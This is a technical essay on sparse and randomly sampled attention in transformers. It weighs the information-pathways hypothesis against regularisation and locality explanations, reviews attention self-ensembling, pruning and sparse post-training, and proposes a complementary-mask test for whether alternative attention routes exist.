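These results have two possible explanations. The pathways explanation is that each sample contains some complete routes, and training them one sample at a time is enough because each route works without the others. The other is that a local sample keeps most of the information useful for predicting text, while the randomness works like dropout and the full-attention phase trains the model to use the remaining information.

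The improvement over dense training seems to come from regularisation, which is also Hussain and colleagues' explanation. Their WikiText-103 models went through the same text about a hundred times, which made overfitting a real risk. In the molecule experiments they switched off attention dropout because SSA already served the same purpose. Large language models, by contrast, often see most of their training text only once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) found that ordinary dropout made models of up to 1.4 billion parameters worse in that setting. If SSA's advantage comes from regularisation, it should also shrink or vanish in single-epoch training.

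Sparsity alone is probably not the cause of the improvement. Ram and colleagues attribute the faster learning they saw with some sparse patterns to the range of scores entering the softmax. Keeping only the highest scores narrows that range and makes the softmax more stable. A pattern that doesn't depend on the input, like SSA's, generally leaves the range about as wide.

A similar gain is possible without random sampling. Press and colleagues trained first on inputs of 128 tokens and then on inputs of 3,072. On WikiText-103 this lowered test perplexity from 18.70 to 17.56, a bigger improvement than SSA's, although with a different baseline. Like SSA, their recipe uses mostly local attention early on and full attention at the end, but it doesn't sample pathways. It can't explain the molecule results, though, and Hussain and colleagues point out that such schedules have worked only for language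 modelling.

The pathways reading still has to explain how a model trained on so few connections can come close to dense performance, though not every such model does. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a six-layer model with 31 million parameters on WikiText-103, using a new random mask at each step that kept 64 of 512 positions. When the mask was removed after training, perplexity was 78.2, compared with 37.3 for a dense model. Hussain and colleagues also sampled 12.5% of connections but favored nearby positions, and their model reached a perplexity of 18.69, compared with 17.98 for a dense model, even before the final phase. The models differ in other ways too, but the results are consistent with the view that locality matters more than the number of routes.

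Shen and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of problem. In a sampled step, the dropped sources get no training signal and do not compete for weight in the softmax. Training therefore does less to push the weights of irrelevant sources towards zero, and when full attention is restored, many small unwanted weights can blur the output. Consistent with this, Aquino-Michaels found flatter attention in the model trained with random masks. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing randomly between full and sparse attention throughout training and pushing the two outputs towards each other.

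Flatter attention also suggests that a model could tolerate sampling without separate pathways. If a head attends a little to each of many similar sources, almost any sample of them will give about the same result. This is the first case in the renormalisation example, and it requires only one mechanism.

Some evidence suggests that restricting one route helps another develop. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained models that alternate attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running memory through the text. With a fixed attention window of 2,048 tokens, the recurrent layers learned little about distant text. They learned much better when each batch used a window of either 128 or 2,048 tokens, chosen at random. With this method, followed by only the long window for the last tenth of training, the 1.4-billion-parameter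 model also reached a slightly lower validation perplexity than with the long window throughout (2.502 against 2.523).

Cabannes and colleagues compare the method to dropout on attention. Their work shows that two routes can compete during training, and that a model may neglect one if the other is always available. This casts doubt on the claim that the presence of one pathway doesn't harm another. It also means that random restriction can build a back-up route as well as reveal one. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with attention heads. Removing the most important head that connects the two halves of a translation model lowered its score by 1.05 BLEU after ordinary training, but by 0.70 after training with their head dropout. Liu and colleagues suspect that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of the same fact, though they tested this only indirectly.

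To decide between the readings, one could first compare SSA with a fixed local window with the same number of connections and the same final phase, and with a dense model with well-tuned attention dropout. Training each model for only one pass over a large body of text would take overfitting out of the comparison. If SSA did no better than the fixed window, locality would be enough to explain its success on text.

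The test on fixed connections described earlier is still needed to show whether the sub-networks can be trained separately. It would train one new model on each of two sets that have no connections in common. If the pathways hypothesis is right, both models should come close to dense performance before they use full attention. If locality is what matters, the model without direct access to the most recent words should do much worse.

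## Does averaging sampled sub-models show that the routes are independent?

SSA training uses every connection at some point, so it can't show whether some connections would work without the rest. Hussain and colleagues also sampled connections after training. They ran a trained model many times on the same input, with a different random sample of connections each time, and averaged the predictions. On some tasks the average was better than the full model's prediction, which they take as evidence for alternative pathways that operate independently.

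The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence for separate pathways. Averaging reduces error whenever the predictions differ, whatever makes them differ.

### How attention self-ensembling works

SSA normally stops when training ends, and the model then uses full attention. Hussain and colleagues form an attention self-ensemble by leaving the sampling on. For each input they draw 50 samples of connections, run the model once with each, and average the outputs, which are next-token probabilities for text and predicted energy gaps for molecules. In the language experiments, each sub-model keeps a quarter of the attention matrix, with the usual preference for nearby positions.

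The method needs no extra training, and the 50 runs can happen in parallel, but together they take a lot of compute. If a sampled run saves as much compute at inference as in training, it uses about 75% as much as a dense run, so 50 of them use as much as about 37 dense predictions.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the title *Self-Ensemble* for an unrelated method, which splits the options of a multiple-choice question into smaller groups and averages a model's answers over many groupings.

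### Where averaging helps and where it hurts

| Training | Full attention | Average of 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| **WikiText-103, test perplexity** | | |
| Dense | 17.98 | 17.46 |
| 25% sampling | 18.13 | 17.42 |
| 25% sampling, then full attention | 17.60 | 17.18 |
| 12.5% sampling, then full attention | 17.92 | 17.69 |
| **Enwik8, test bits per byte** | | |
| Dense | 1.028 | 1.042 |
| 25% sampling in the last 12 layers | 1.024 | 1.029 |
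| 25% sampling, then full attention | 1.029 | 1.035 |
| **Molecules, mean error** | | |
| 20% of atoms hidden | 0.0895 | 0.0865 |
| 20% hidden, then full attention | 0.0876 | 0.0877 |
| 50% hidden | 0.0964 | 0.0945 |
| 50% hidden, then full attention | 0.0908 | 0.1005 |

Lower values are better throughout. On WikiText-103, averaging helped every model that Hussain and colleagues tried, including the densely trained one. The gain in that model is their best evidence, because its training did not prepare it for SSA. Each row also compares two ways of running the same trained model, so chance differences between training runs matter less here than they did for the training results.

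On Enwik8 averaging made every model worse, which Hussain and colleagues again put down to the difficulty of predicting the important connections between characters.

On molecules, averaging helped at every level of sampling when training didn't end with a full-attention phase. After such a phase, it helped only when the draws hid 10% of the atoms (0.0895 to 0.0884), and it made the results much worse when they hid half. Hussain and colleagues think that the final phase makes the pathways harder for uniform sampling to find. A simpler explanation is that the network has adapted to whole molecules, so half a molecule is an unfamiliar input that causes similar mistakes in every draw. On WikiText-103, the final phase improved the ensemble from 17.42 to 17.18, perhaps because a local sample of text leaves out less that the model relies on.

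The average overtook full attention after more than 20 draws for the densely trained language model, two to five for the language models trained with SSA, and three to five for the molecule models.

### The argument from a single draw

An average of sub-models can match the full model, so Hussain and colleagues think of the transformer as an ensemble that attention merges internally. A few draws from a fixed distribution are enough for this, so they conclude that the distribution of pathways is predictable. They also conclude that the pathways are independent, since even one random draw is "not significantly worse" than full attention.

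The last of these is the only direct argument for independence, and it fails in both directions. Suppose a model has two independent routes to an answer, each made of five connections. A random quarter of the connections contains all of a given route in only about one draw in 1,024, so about 998 draws in 1,000 break both routes, and the drop is drastic even though the routes are independent.

Suppose instead that a single head averages 100 positions, each carrying the same signal of 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The head's output is off by about 0.1 when it averages all 100 positions and by about 0.2 when it averages 25 drawn at random. Sampling loses little accuracy here, even though only one head is doing one computation.

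The good performance of the whole ensemble doesn't show that a few connections suffice either, because together the sub-models use nearly all the connections that the full model uses. An average connection appears in about 12 of the 50 draws, and the chance that it appears in none is less than one in a million.

### The error of an average

How much can averaging help? For squared error there is an exact answer. Let $e_m$ be the error of predictor $m$ on some input. The average of $M$ predictors has the error $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m$, and its square is

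$$\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m e_m\right)^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\left(\sum_m e_m^2+\sum_{m\neq n}e_m e_n\right)$$

The first sum has $M$ terms and the second has $M(M-1)$. Let $A$ be the mean squared error of one predictor, and let $C$ be the mean product of two different predictors' errors. Taking means over inputs and draws then gives

$$\frac{MA+M(M-1)C}{M^2}=C+\frac{A-C}{M}$$

With $A=1$, $C=0.6$ and $M=50$, the error is $0.6+0.4/50=0.608$. With two draws it is 0.8, and with five it is 0.68. However many draws are used, the error stays above 0.6, because all the predictors share that part of it.

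The mean squared difference between two predictions is $2(A-C)$, since $(e_1-e_2)^2=e_1^2+e_2^2-2e_1e_2$. Averaging can therefore gain at most half the mean squared difference between draws over a single draw. The formula does not depend on why the draws differ.

Averaging can reduce error even when the model does the same computation on every run. Suppose a full model has a mean squared error of 0.62, and we add fresh random noise with a variance of 0.38 to its output on each run. A single run then has an error of 1, and the average of 50 runs has an error of about 0.628. The error falls with each extra run, as it does for SSA.

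Noise of this kind can't push the error below the full model's 0.62. An ensemble beats the full model only if $C$ is lower than the full model's error, $F$, and only with more than $(A-C)/(F-C)$ draws. In the first example, with $A=1$ and $C=0.6$, a full model with an error of 0.7 loses to an average of more than four draws. A full model with an error of 0.62 loses only to an average of more than 20, and the loss from taking a single draw is then 19 times the most that averaging could gain. Log loss follows the formula only roughly, but the densely trained language model needed 20 or more draws, which suggests that its single draws were poor compared with the small gain from averaging. This makes the single-draw argument weakest for ordinary transformers, which the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

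The formula also allows a rough test of whether the sub-models are independent, meaning that their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors are uncorrelated and average zero, $C$ is zero and the squared error falls to $A/M$. A typical error then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, or about seven for 50 draws. The molecule ensemble with 20% of atoms hidden had a mean error of 0.0865, so with uncorrelated errors a single draw would have had an error of about 0.61, roughly seven times the full model's. But Hussain and colleagues report that single draws do almost as well as the full model, so the sub-models must share most of their errors.

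This rules out the strongest reading of "independent", but the hypothesis could still hold, because even separately trained networks make many of the same mistakes when they learn from the same data.

Averaging still beat full attention on the molecules by more than noise alone would explain. Some of that gap comes from an unfair comparison, because a model trained only on partial molecules was tested on whole ones. But the ensemble's 0.0865 is also better than the 0.0876 that the same kind of model reached after its full-attention phase. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to the full model having too much capacity and overfitting, while the sub-models are simpler. If a chance pattern in the training data affects a prediction only when certain connections are present, averaging over draws weakens its effect. This explanation requires the fitted noise to depend on particular connections,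 but it doesn't require complete routes that each work alone.

### A lower loss without better information

For language, log loss also favours averaging. Because the curve of $-\ln p$ bends upwards, the loss of the average prediction is lower than the average loss whenever the predictions differ. Suppose one sub-model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.204. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693. With two possible tokens, a model that always assigns each a probability of 0.5 has the same loss, so the improvement from 1.204 doesn't require useful information in either sub-model.

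That example compares the ensemble with its members, but averaging can beat the full model in a similar way if the full model is overconfident. Suppose a model always gives its favourite of two tokens a probability of 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time. Its mean loss is 0.470. If random noise makes it alternate between 0.99 and 0.91, the averaged probability is 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.346, even though the favourite token never changes.

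The WikiText-103 models could plausibly be overconfident, given how often they saw the same training text. The improvement in perplexity is also small, from 17.98 to 17.46, which is a drop of 0.029 in the loss. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's final scores by a constant before the softmax, would make the predictions less extreme without sampling any connections. It requires tuning only one number on validation data. Hussain and colleagues don't report a comparison with temperature scaling, so we can't tell how much of the gain it would reproduce.

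A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean better generated text. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) points out that sampling a token from the average of several models' distributions is equivalent to sampling from one model picked at random. In an attention self-ensemble, picking one of the 50 sub-models at random for each token would therefore produce text with exactly the same statistics as averaging all 50. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the token comes up half the time either way.

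### Three missing controls

Separate routes would be a better explanation of the gains if they survived three further experiments.

Two random quarters of the attention matrix overlap, so two sub-models that both do well may depend on the same few connections. An experimenter could divide the source positions in each layer into four disjoint groups and run four sub-models, each reading from only one group. If all four did well, no single set of connections would be essential. The sub-models might still do the same computation on different copies of the information, as in the example of the head that averages 100 positions.

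Hussain and colleagues report the performance of the average but not $A$, $C$ or the disagreement between draws, which they could easily have computed from the predictions they already had. A useful baseline would be the disagreement between two transformers trained separately on the same text. If two draws from one model disagreed much less than that, they would be only loosely comparable to an ensemble.

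**Equal-sized noise outside attention.** One could keep every attention connection and add noise elsewhere, such as in the feed-forward layers, until a single run had the same loss as a single SSA draw. If averaging 50 such runs also gave a perplexity of about 17.46, the gain would not be specific to attention routes.

Research on random changes to a model's weights offers a close parallel to this last control. *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Gan and Isola, describes a method that makes thousands of copies of a language model, adds random noise to the weights of each, keeps the best copies and lets them vote on the answer. The gains were large, and the paper proposes that they arise because many specialists for different tasks lie close to the weights of any large, well-trained model. Like the work on information pathways, the paper treats the success of a random sample as evidence for hidden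 structure.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then left the weights unchanged and instead added fixed random noise to each copy's final token scores, making some tokens more likely and others less. Each copy answered a small set of practice questions, and the best 50 voted on the test answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%. Noise in the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of copies and 80.7% with five times as many. In a larger comparison, the two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

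The gain depended little on which weights received the noise. On an arithmetic puzzle, adding noise only to the first layer's query and key weights gave 85–89% of the full gain, and adding it only to the feed-forward input weights gave 96–99%. Even ordinary random sampling of answers, followed by a vote, reached 77.7% on the mathematics problems. Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains, though they don't rule out useful structure in the nearby weights.

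The parallel is imperfect because attention self-ensembling has no selection step and averages probabilities instead of counting votes. But the same experiment would be easy to run on attention self-ensembling, and until someone does, there is no reason to prefer the structural explanation.

### Sampling other parts of the network

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, also averages random variants of one network, but it assumes nothing about attention routes. It leaves dropout on during prediction and uses the spread of the answers over several runs to measure uncertainty. Hussain and colleagues describe it as the closest method to their own but report no direct comparison. Monte Carlo dropout applied only to the feed-forward parts would serve as the missing noise control.

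Hussain and colleagues did use dropout at prediction time in their later molecular model, the Triplet Graph Transformer. They applied their source dropout, which closely resembles SSA, at a rate of 30%, and also skipped whole blocks and zeroed individual values in the same runs. Averaging four or five runs was enough to beat a single run without dropout, even after the model had some extra training to run that way, and the benefit levelled off at about 50 runs. In a smaller 12-layer version, the mean error fell from 85.1 to 84.2 thousandths of an electronvolt. Because the runs combined several sources of randomness, none of this gain can be credited to attention in particular.

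For some molecules, the individual predictions fell into several clusters, and the correct value often lay in the largest. Separate routes that reach different answers could produce this pattern, but so could different predictions of the molecule's shape. The model first predicts the distances between atoms and then the energy gap, and both stages are random.

Mixture-of-experts models provide evidence that averaging can help without any cuts to attention. These models replace the feed-forward part of a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Zibakhsh, Samragh and colleagues (2025), in *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think*, added noise to the router's scores so that each run used somewhat different experts, then averaged the predicted probabilities. With 32 runs, a model with 7 billion parameters reached the WikiText-103 perplexity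 they would expect from one with 10.5 billion. In their setup for this model, all the runs shared the stored keys and values for earlier tokens.

So a perplexity gain from averaging doesn't require different attention connections. The experiment by Zibakhsh and colleagues isn't quite the missing control, because they tuned the noise in each layer and compared the result only with the unmodified model. One could also regard different sets of experts as another kind of alternative route. They also found that lower perplexity did not always bring more correct answers, and two of their three models did not improve at all on one set of arithmetic problems.

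### Networks with independence built in

*Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier trained to contain independent sub-networks. The design, called MIMO (multi-input, multi-output), takes three images at once and gives an answer for each. During training the three images are unrelated, so information about one is useless for classifying the others, and the network learns to process them separately. At test time it receives three copies of the same image and averages its three answers.

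Havasi and colleagues then checked for independence in two ways that nobody has yet applied to information pathways. They found that the sub-networks disagreed with each other as often as separately trained networks do. They also changed one input at a time and found that almost every internal value in the network responded to only one of the inputs, so the sub-networks occupied separate parts of the network.

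They had a good control as well, a network with one input and three output layers. Its three answers were nearly identical on every test image, since all three relied on the same features. These are the results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes:

| Network | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 0.875 |
| One input, three outputs | 79.5% | 0.834 |
| MIMO with three sub-networks | 82.0% | 0.690 |
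| Four separately trained networks | 82.7% | 0.666 |

The control network improved the log loss by 0.041, although its answers hardly differed from one another and its accuracy was slightly lower. Self-ensembling gained less, 0.029, on the densely trained WikiText-103 model. The two tasks are very different, and the control network also trained for longer than the standard one, but a small improvement in log loss is clearly possible without several independent predictors. MIMO's gain was much larger and came with higher accuracy.

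Independence also made each MIMO sub-network slightly worse than a whole network of the same size, and the ensemble did best with two to four sub-networks. On ImageNet, a standard 50-layer network didn't have enough capacity for even two independent sub-networks. Havasi and colleagues got a benefit there only by giving both inputs the same image 60% of the time during training, so that the sub-networks could share features. Ordinary transformer training has no unrelated inputs like MIMO's to force routes to separate. If sharing features takes less capacity, there is little reason to expect training to produce separate routes by itself.

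Gabetni and colleagues instead separate attention heads after training. They make several copies of one transformer, prune different heads from each, and merge the remaining heads into a single model, so that the ensemble runs in one pass. The pruning makes the members differ, so their usefulness is evidence that such members can be built, which is a weaker claim than that they already existed in the original transformer.

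Separation within a transformer can also lead to a division of labour. *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms* (Lamb, He and colleagues, 2021) splits the vector at each position into parts, called mechanisms, and gives each its own attention and feed-forward weights. The mechanisms can exchange information only through a small extra attention step, without which each would be a separate transformer. They also compete: when one takes in more information at a position, the others take in less.

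Lamb and colleagues tested the design on artificial images with a handwritten digit on the left and an unrelated photograph on the right. One mechanism became active only on the digit and the other only on the photograph. In recordings of noisy speech, one specialised in the speech and the other in the rest of the audio. These mechanisms are independent in that each can process its own input while the other's input changes, but neither could replace the other. An ensemble, as the pathways hypothesis uses the term, needs sub-models that can each do the whole task.

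The benefit for language was small. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, two competing mechanisms lowered the validation loss from 2.040 to 2.027 at the same number of parameters. Lamb and colleagues got this gain only by leaving the first two layers and the last one undivided. When they split every layer, the loss was 2.112, worse than the 2.096 of an ordinary BERT of the same size.

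## How few attention connections does a trained transformer need?

Less than half a percent of the attention connections can be enough if the model gets some further training. Without that training, the number needed depends on the task. A model can look up one fact in a long document with 5% of its connections, but it may get worse at counting words across the document when it loses half of them.

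### Three ways to thin out attention

The most direct experiment is to skip the connections in a trained model that seem to have small attention weights, without changing its learned weights. If the model still works, the remaining connections were enough for that model. A failure is harder to interpret, because the method may have kept the wrong connections.

Researchers can also have a model learn which connections to use, either from the start or after ordinary training. This can produce much sparser models. But the training changes the weights, so success shows only that a transformer can do the task with few connections, and the original model may have done it differently.

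The simplest option is a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the text. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, five out of every six layers can read only from the last 1,024 tokens. The success of such models shows that most layers don't need distant connections if a few others have them. For models that are already trained, though, *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that patterns that adapt to the text consistently do better than fixed ones.

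### Cutting connections without retraining

Nawrot and colleagues compared six ways of skipping connections in finished models. They tested three families of models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, and removed up to 95% of the connections. How much a model could lose depended heavily on the task:

| Information needed | Example | Share removed when accuracy suffers |
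|---|---|---|
| One passage | Answer a question about one document among many | Little loss even at 95% |
| Several separate facts | Answer 16 questions about different chapters of a story | 80–90% |
| Scattered facts, or most of the text | Follow a chain of variable assignments; find the ten most frequent words | 50–67% with some methods |

This order makes sense because a single fact occupies a few positions, so a few attention connections can retrieve it. To find the most frequent words, a model has to gather information from most of the text, at least indirectly, so no small set of connections may be enough.

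A model can do without a larger share of its attention connections on longer texts. With 5% of the connections, accuracy fell by about 33% relative to full attention on texts of 16,000 tokens, but by only 20% on texts of 64,000. To keep the loss at 20%, a model needed about 10% of the connections at the shorter length and 5% at the longer one. Each token therefore needed to attend to roughly 1,600 positions in the shorter texts and 3,200 in the longer ones, so the number of connections needed per token still rose with length.

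The useful connections also change from one token to the next. Quest keeps the keys and values of the whole text and selects which parts to use for each new token, while SnapKV permanently discards those that look unimportant. Quest did better overall, partly because a position can be useless for one token and important for a later one.

A model that fails after such cuts might have worked with equally few connections if they had been chosen better. These methods choose connections by their estimated attention weight, but a connection with a small weight can carry essential information. They also often keep or drop whole blocks of positions, because hardware handles blocks efficiently. Nawrot and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far these choices are from the best possible ones.

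Keeping only the connections with the largest weights can still discard much of the total attention weight. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), which introduced a trainable method from DeepSeek, cites a measurement in which the top 20% of connections had only 70% of the total. By the error formula for SSA, dropping the other 80% of connections would change a head's output by 0.3 times the difference between what the dropped and kept groups carry. The paper argues that removing connections after training pushes a model away from what it has learned and particularly threatens heads specialised in retrieving earlier text. It recommends training with sparse attention from the start.

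### Training a model down to less than half a percent

Draye, Lei and colleagues went much further by training finished models to use fewer connections, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They gave each attention connection a gate that is either open or closed. The query and key determine the probability that it opens:

$$G_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^{T}k_j)\big),\qquad o_i=\sum_j G_{ij}A_{ij}v_j$$

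Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, so the gate opens half the time if the product of query and key is 0, and about one time in 400 if it is −6. A closed gate removes the connection after the softmax.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the loss stays at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|G^{(l)}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}\le\tau$$

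Training minimizes the number of open gates plus $\lambda(\text{loss}-\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the target loss. $\lambda$ rises when the loss is above the target and falls when the loss is below it. The pressure to close gates therefore increases until predictions start to get worse, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how many connections to keep.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
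| Input length in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Further training steps | 1,200,000 | 400,000 |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. At the targets, perplexity is about 2% higher than before for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo. The sparse OLMo model also kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks. In a preliminary test on longer inputs (8,192 tokens), a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model kept about 0.4% of its connections. It found a sentence hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the dense model.

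The percentages make these models seem sparser than they are. An average head in the sparse GPT-2 has far fewer than one open connection per position, so for most positions it has none. But the model's 144 heads together have between 10 and 20 open connections per position, depending on whether the 0.22% is a share of all connections or only of those the causal mask allows. In the Llama model, 0.4% of the connections still gives each head at least 16 per position on average.

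Draye and colleagues also measured how many parts of the model a behaviour required. They replaced each head's output with its value on an altered prompt and ranked the heads by how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer. They then kept just enough of the highest-ranked heads to account for 90% of that preference. To copy a string of letters, the dense GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one 9. Across the tasks they tried, sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

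The clearest example is a pair of small transformers, each with four layers and one head per layer, that learned to add two-digit numbers correctly. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spread over all the positions, and the attention patterns revealed little about how the model did the sum. The model trained with a sparsity penalty computed each digit of the answer by attending to the corresponding input digits in the first layer, then to the carry in the second layer if there was one. For the tens digit of 47 + 38, it would attend to the 4 and the 3, then to the carried 1. For 42 + 35, it would skip the second step because there is no carry.

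The sparse model was trained separately from the ordinary one, so it is not the ordinary model with its spare routes removed. The ordinary model may also need many of its scattered reads together, in which case those reads are not alternative routes.

### Learned selection in large models

DeepSeek uses learned selection in some of its main language models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a method called DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small scoring network, the indexer, rates every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

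$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The indexer's queries $q$ and keys $k$ are separate from those of the main attention, and it computes the weights $w$ from the current token. The model then attends only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of the positions in a text of 128,000 tokens and all of them in a text of 2,000.

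DeepSeek added this method to an existing dense model in two stages. It first trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps to imitate the dense model's attention. It then trained the whole model with the selection switched on for another 15,000 steps, using 944 billion tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor and scored four points higher on an outside test of long-context reasoning.

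The first stage fits the claim that useful connections are predictable, but the indexer predicts them from content, while Hussain and colleagues relied mainly on distance. The final performance doesn't show that the dense model could already work well with 2,048 tokens, because it was measured after so much retraining. Testing the model between the two stages, with selection on and the main weights unchanged, would show how much the retraining contributed.

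Z.ai's GLM-5 models also use this method. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets of tokens, so a layer can reuse an earlier layer's selection. *IndexCache* (2026) also reuses selections across layers, which avoids scoring every token again in each layer. The overlap could mean that layers read the same information and could replace each other, but each layer has its own queries, so it could also read different information from the same positions.

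Connections are harder to count in DeepSeek's later models because one read brings in information from several positions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that compress neighbouring tokens into shared entries and then select among those entries. Other layers compress the text more heavily and read all the resulting entries. These models' selection rates are therefore not comparable with Draye and colleagues' 0.4%. For a million-token text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needs, and a tenth of the memory for stored keys and values.

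### One sufficient set does not imply a second

All the experiments so far look for one set of connections that works. Suppose A and B are two sets with no connections in common, and a model answers correctly if its score for the right word is at least 3. The table shows the score in three possible models:

| Connections present | B is idle | A and B are interchangeable | A and B are independent |
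|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Keeping only A gives a score of 4 in every case, which shows that A suffices but not what B does. Running B alone shows whether there is a second route. Testing whether the two sets are independent requires all four rows. Adding A raises the score by 4 when B is absent. When B is present, adding A raises the score by 4 if the sets are independent and by nothing if they are interchangeable.

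Removing B from the full model isn't enough to find a second route, because the score stays at 4 whether B is idle or interchangeable with A. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) similarly notes that when circuits are redundant, a component may affect a behaviour only after the main circuit is removed.

Sparse post-training is particularly unsuited to finding alternative sets of connections because it penalizes open gates. If sets A and B are each sufficient, keeping both requires extra open gates and improves the loss little or not at all, so training should close one set. The final 0.4% of connections would look much the same whether the original model had one sufficient set or two hundred.

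### The complementary-mask test

A better experiment would search for a second set after banning the first:

1. Keep the model's learned weights fixed, and find a small set A that gives nearly the full model's loss on new text.
2. Ban every connection in A, and search just as thoroughly for a sufficient set B among the rest.
3. Run the model with A only, B only, both and neither, removing connections after the softmax so that the remaining ones don't automatically get more weight.
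4. Repeat the search with both sets banned, until it fails.

Comparing against random sets of the same size would show whether the search had found anything special. Both sets should probably keep the reads from the first token, since banning these heavily weighted reads might disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. B might also just read another copy of the same information, as with the disjoint groups of positions suggested earlier.

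Nobody appears to have published this test for attention connections. The closest study, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), examines links between components, such as from one head to a later head. These links are the same for every position and every sentence. GPT-2 has about 32,500 of them.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2 on completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the park. John gave a ball to" with the right name. They kept the model's weights fixed and searched for a small set of links that was enough for the task when all other links were set to zero. They then searched again, penalizing reuse of links from the first set. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 links, and with either one the model completed every sentence correctly. The sets shared 96 links, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. Pairs of sets for eight other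 groups of language tasks also had little overlap, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

This is strong evidence that different sets of links can each suffice, but not that they work independently. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 links remained. So either the second set depends on the 96 shared links, or the rest of the network disrupts it once the first set is gone. Running the second set alone, without the shared links, would help decide between these explanations. The failure is also partly a result of the search method, which favoured sets whose removal breaks the task.

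*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a smaller but exhaustive test on individual neurons, the internal values of the feed-forward parts. Three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model give the first step's answer, such as Simba instead of Scar.

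Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 model-question pairs. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models had two mechanisms, because the neurons' effects were nearly additive. Suppose each of 12 neurons shifts the score by 1, and Scar initially leads by 5.5. Any six neurons are then enough to change the answer, so the 12 can be split into two sets that each suffice. If Scar instead leads by 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, so there can't be two separate sets, even though each neuron has the same effect as before.

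The data fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the initial preference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. However, Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Many attention connections could likewise each make a small contribution to one computation. A complementary-mask test should therefore report the full scores as well as the number of sets that pass a threshold.

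### Did the sparse routes already exist?

If a model still works with fewer connections and its weights unchanged, the routes it uses must already have been possible in the original. This applies to the question answering that Nawrot and colleagues tested with 5% of the connections. It also applies to Chen and colleagues' sets of links, but picking about a thousand links out of 32,500 by gradient descent is itself a kind of training, and may find combinations that the full model never relies on.

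Sparse post-training probably builds new routes as well as keeping old ones. Draye and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after post-training and found that 40–50% of the most important heads were the same. But the connections that stayed open overlapped by only 5–10% with the strongest ones in the corresponding dense head, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They conclude that post-training partly reorganises the computation. They also mention that imposing a hard limit on the number of connections straight after training breaks a model, which would be surprising if it already had a complete set of very sparse routes.

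Both overlap figures are hard to interpret. The overlap between heads depends on how many heads the comparison includes. Two random sets of 61 out of 144 would share 42% of their heads on average. The overlap between connections is measured by ranking the dense model's connections by attention weight, and GPT-2's later layers put a lot of weight on the first token. The sparse model drops nearly all connections to that token from the sixth layer on. If those connections contributed little, the two models may share more of their useful connections than 5–10% suggests.

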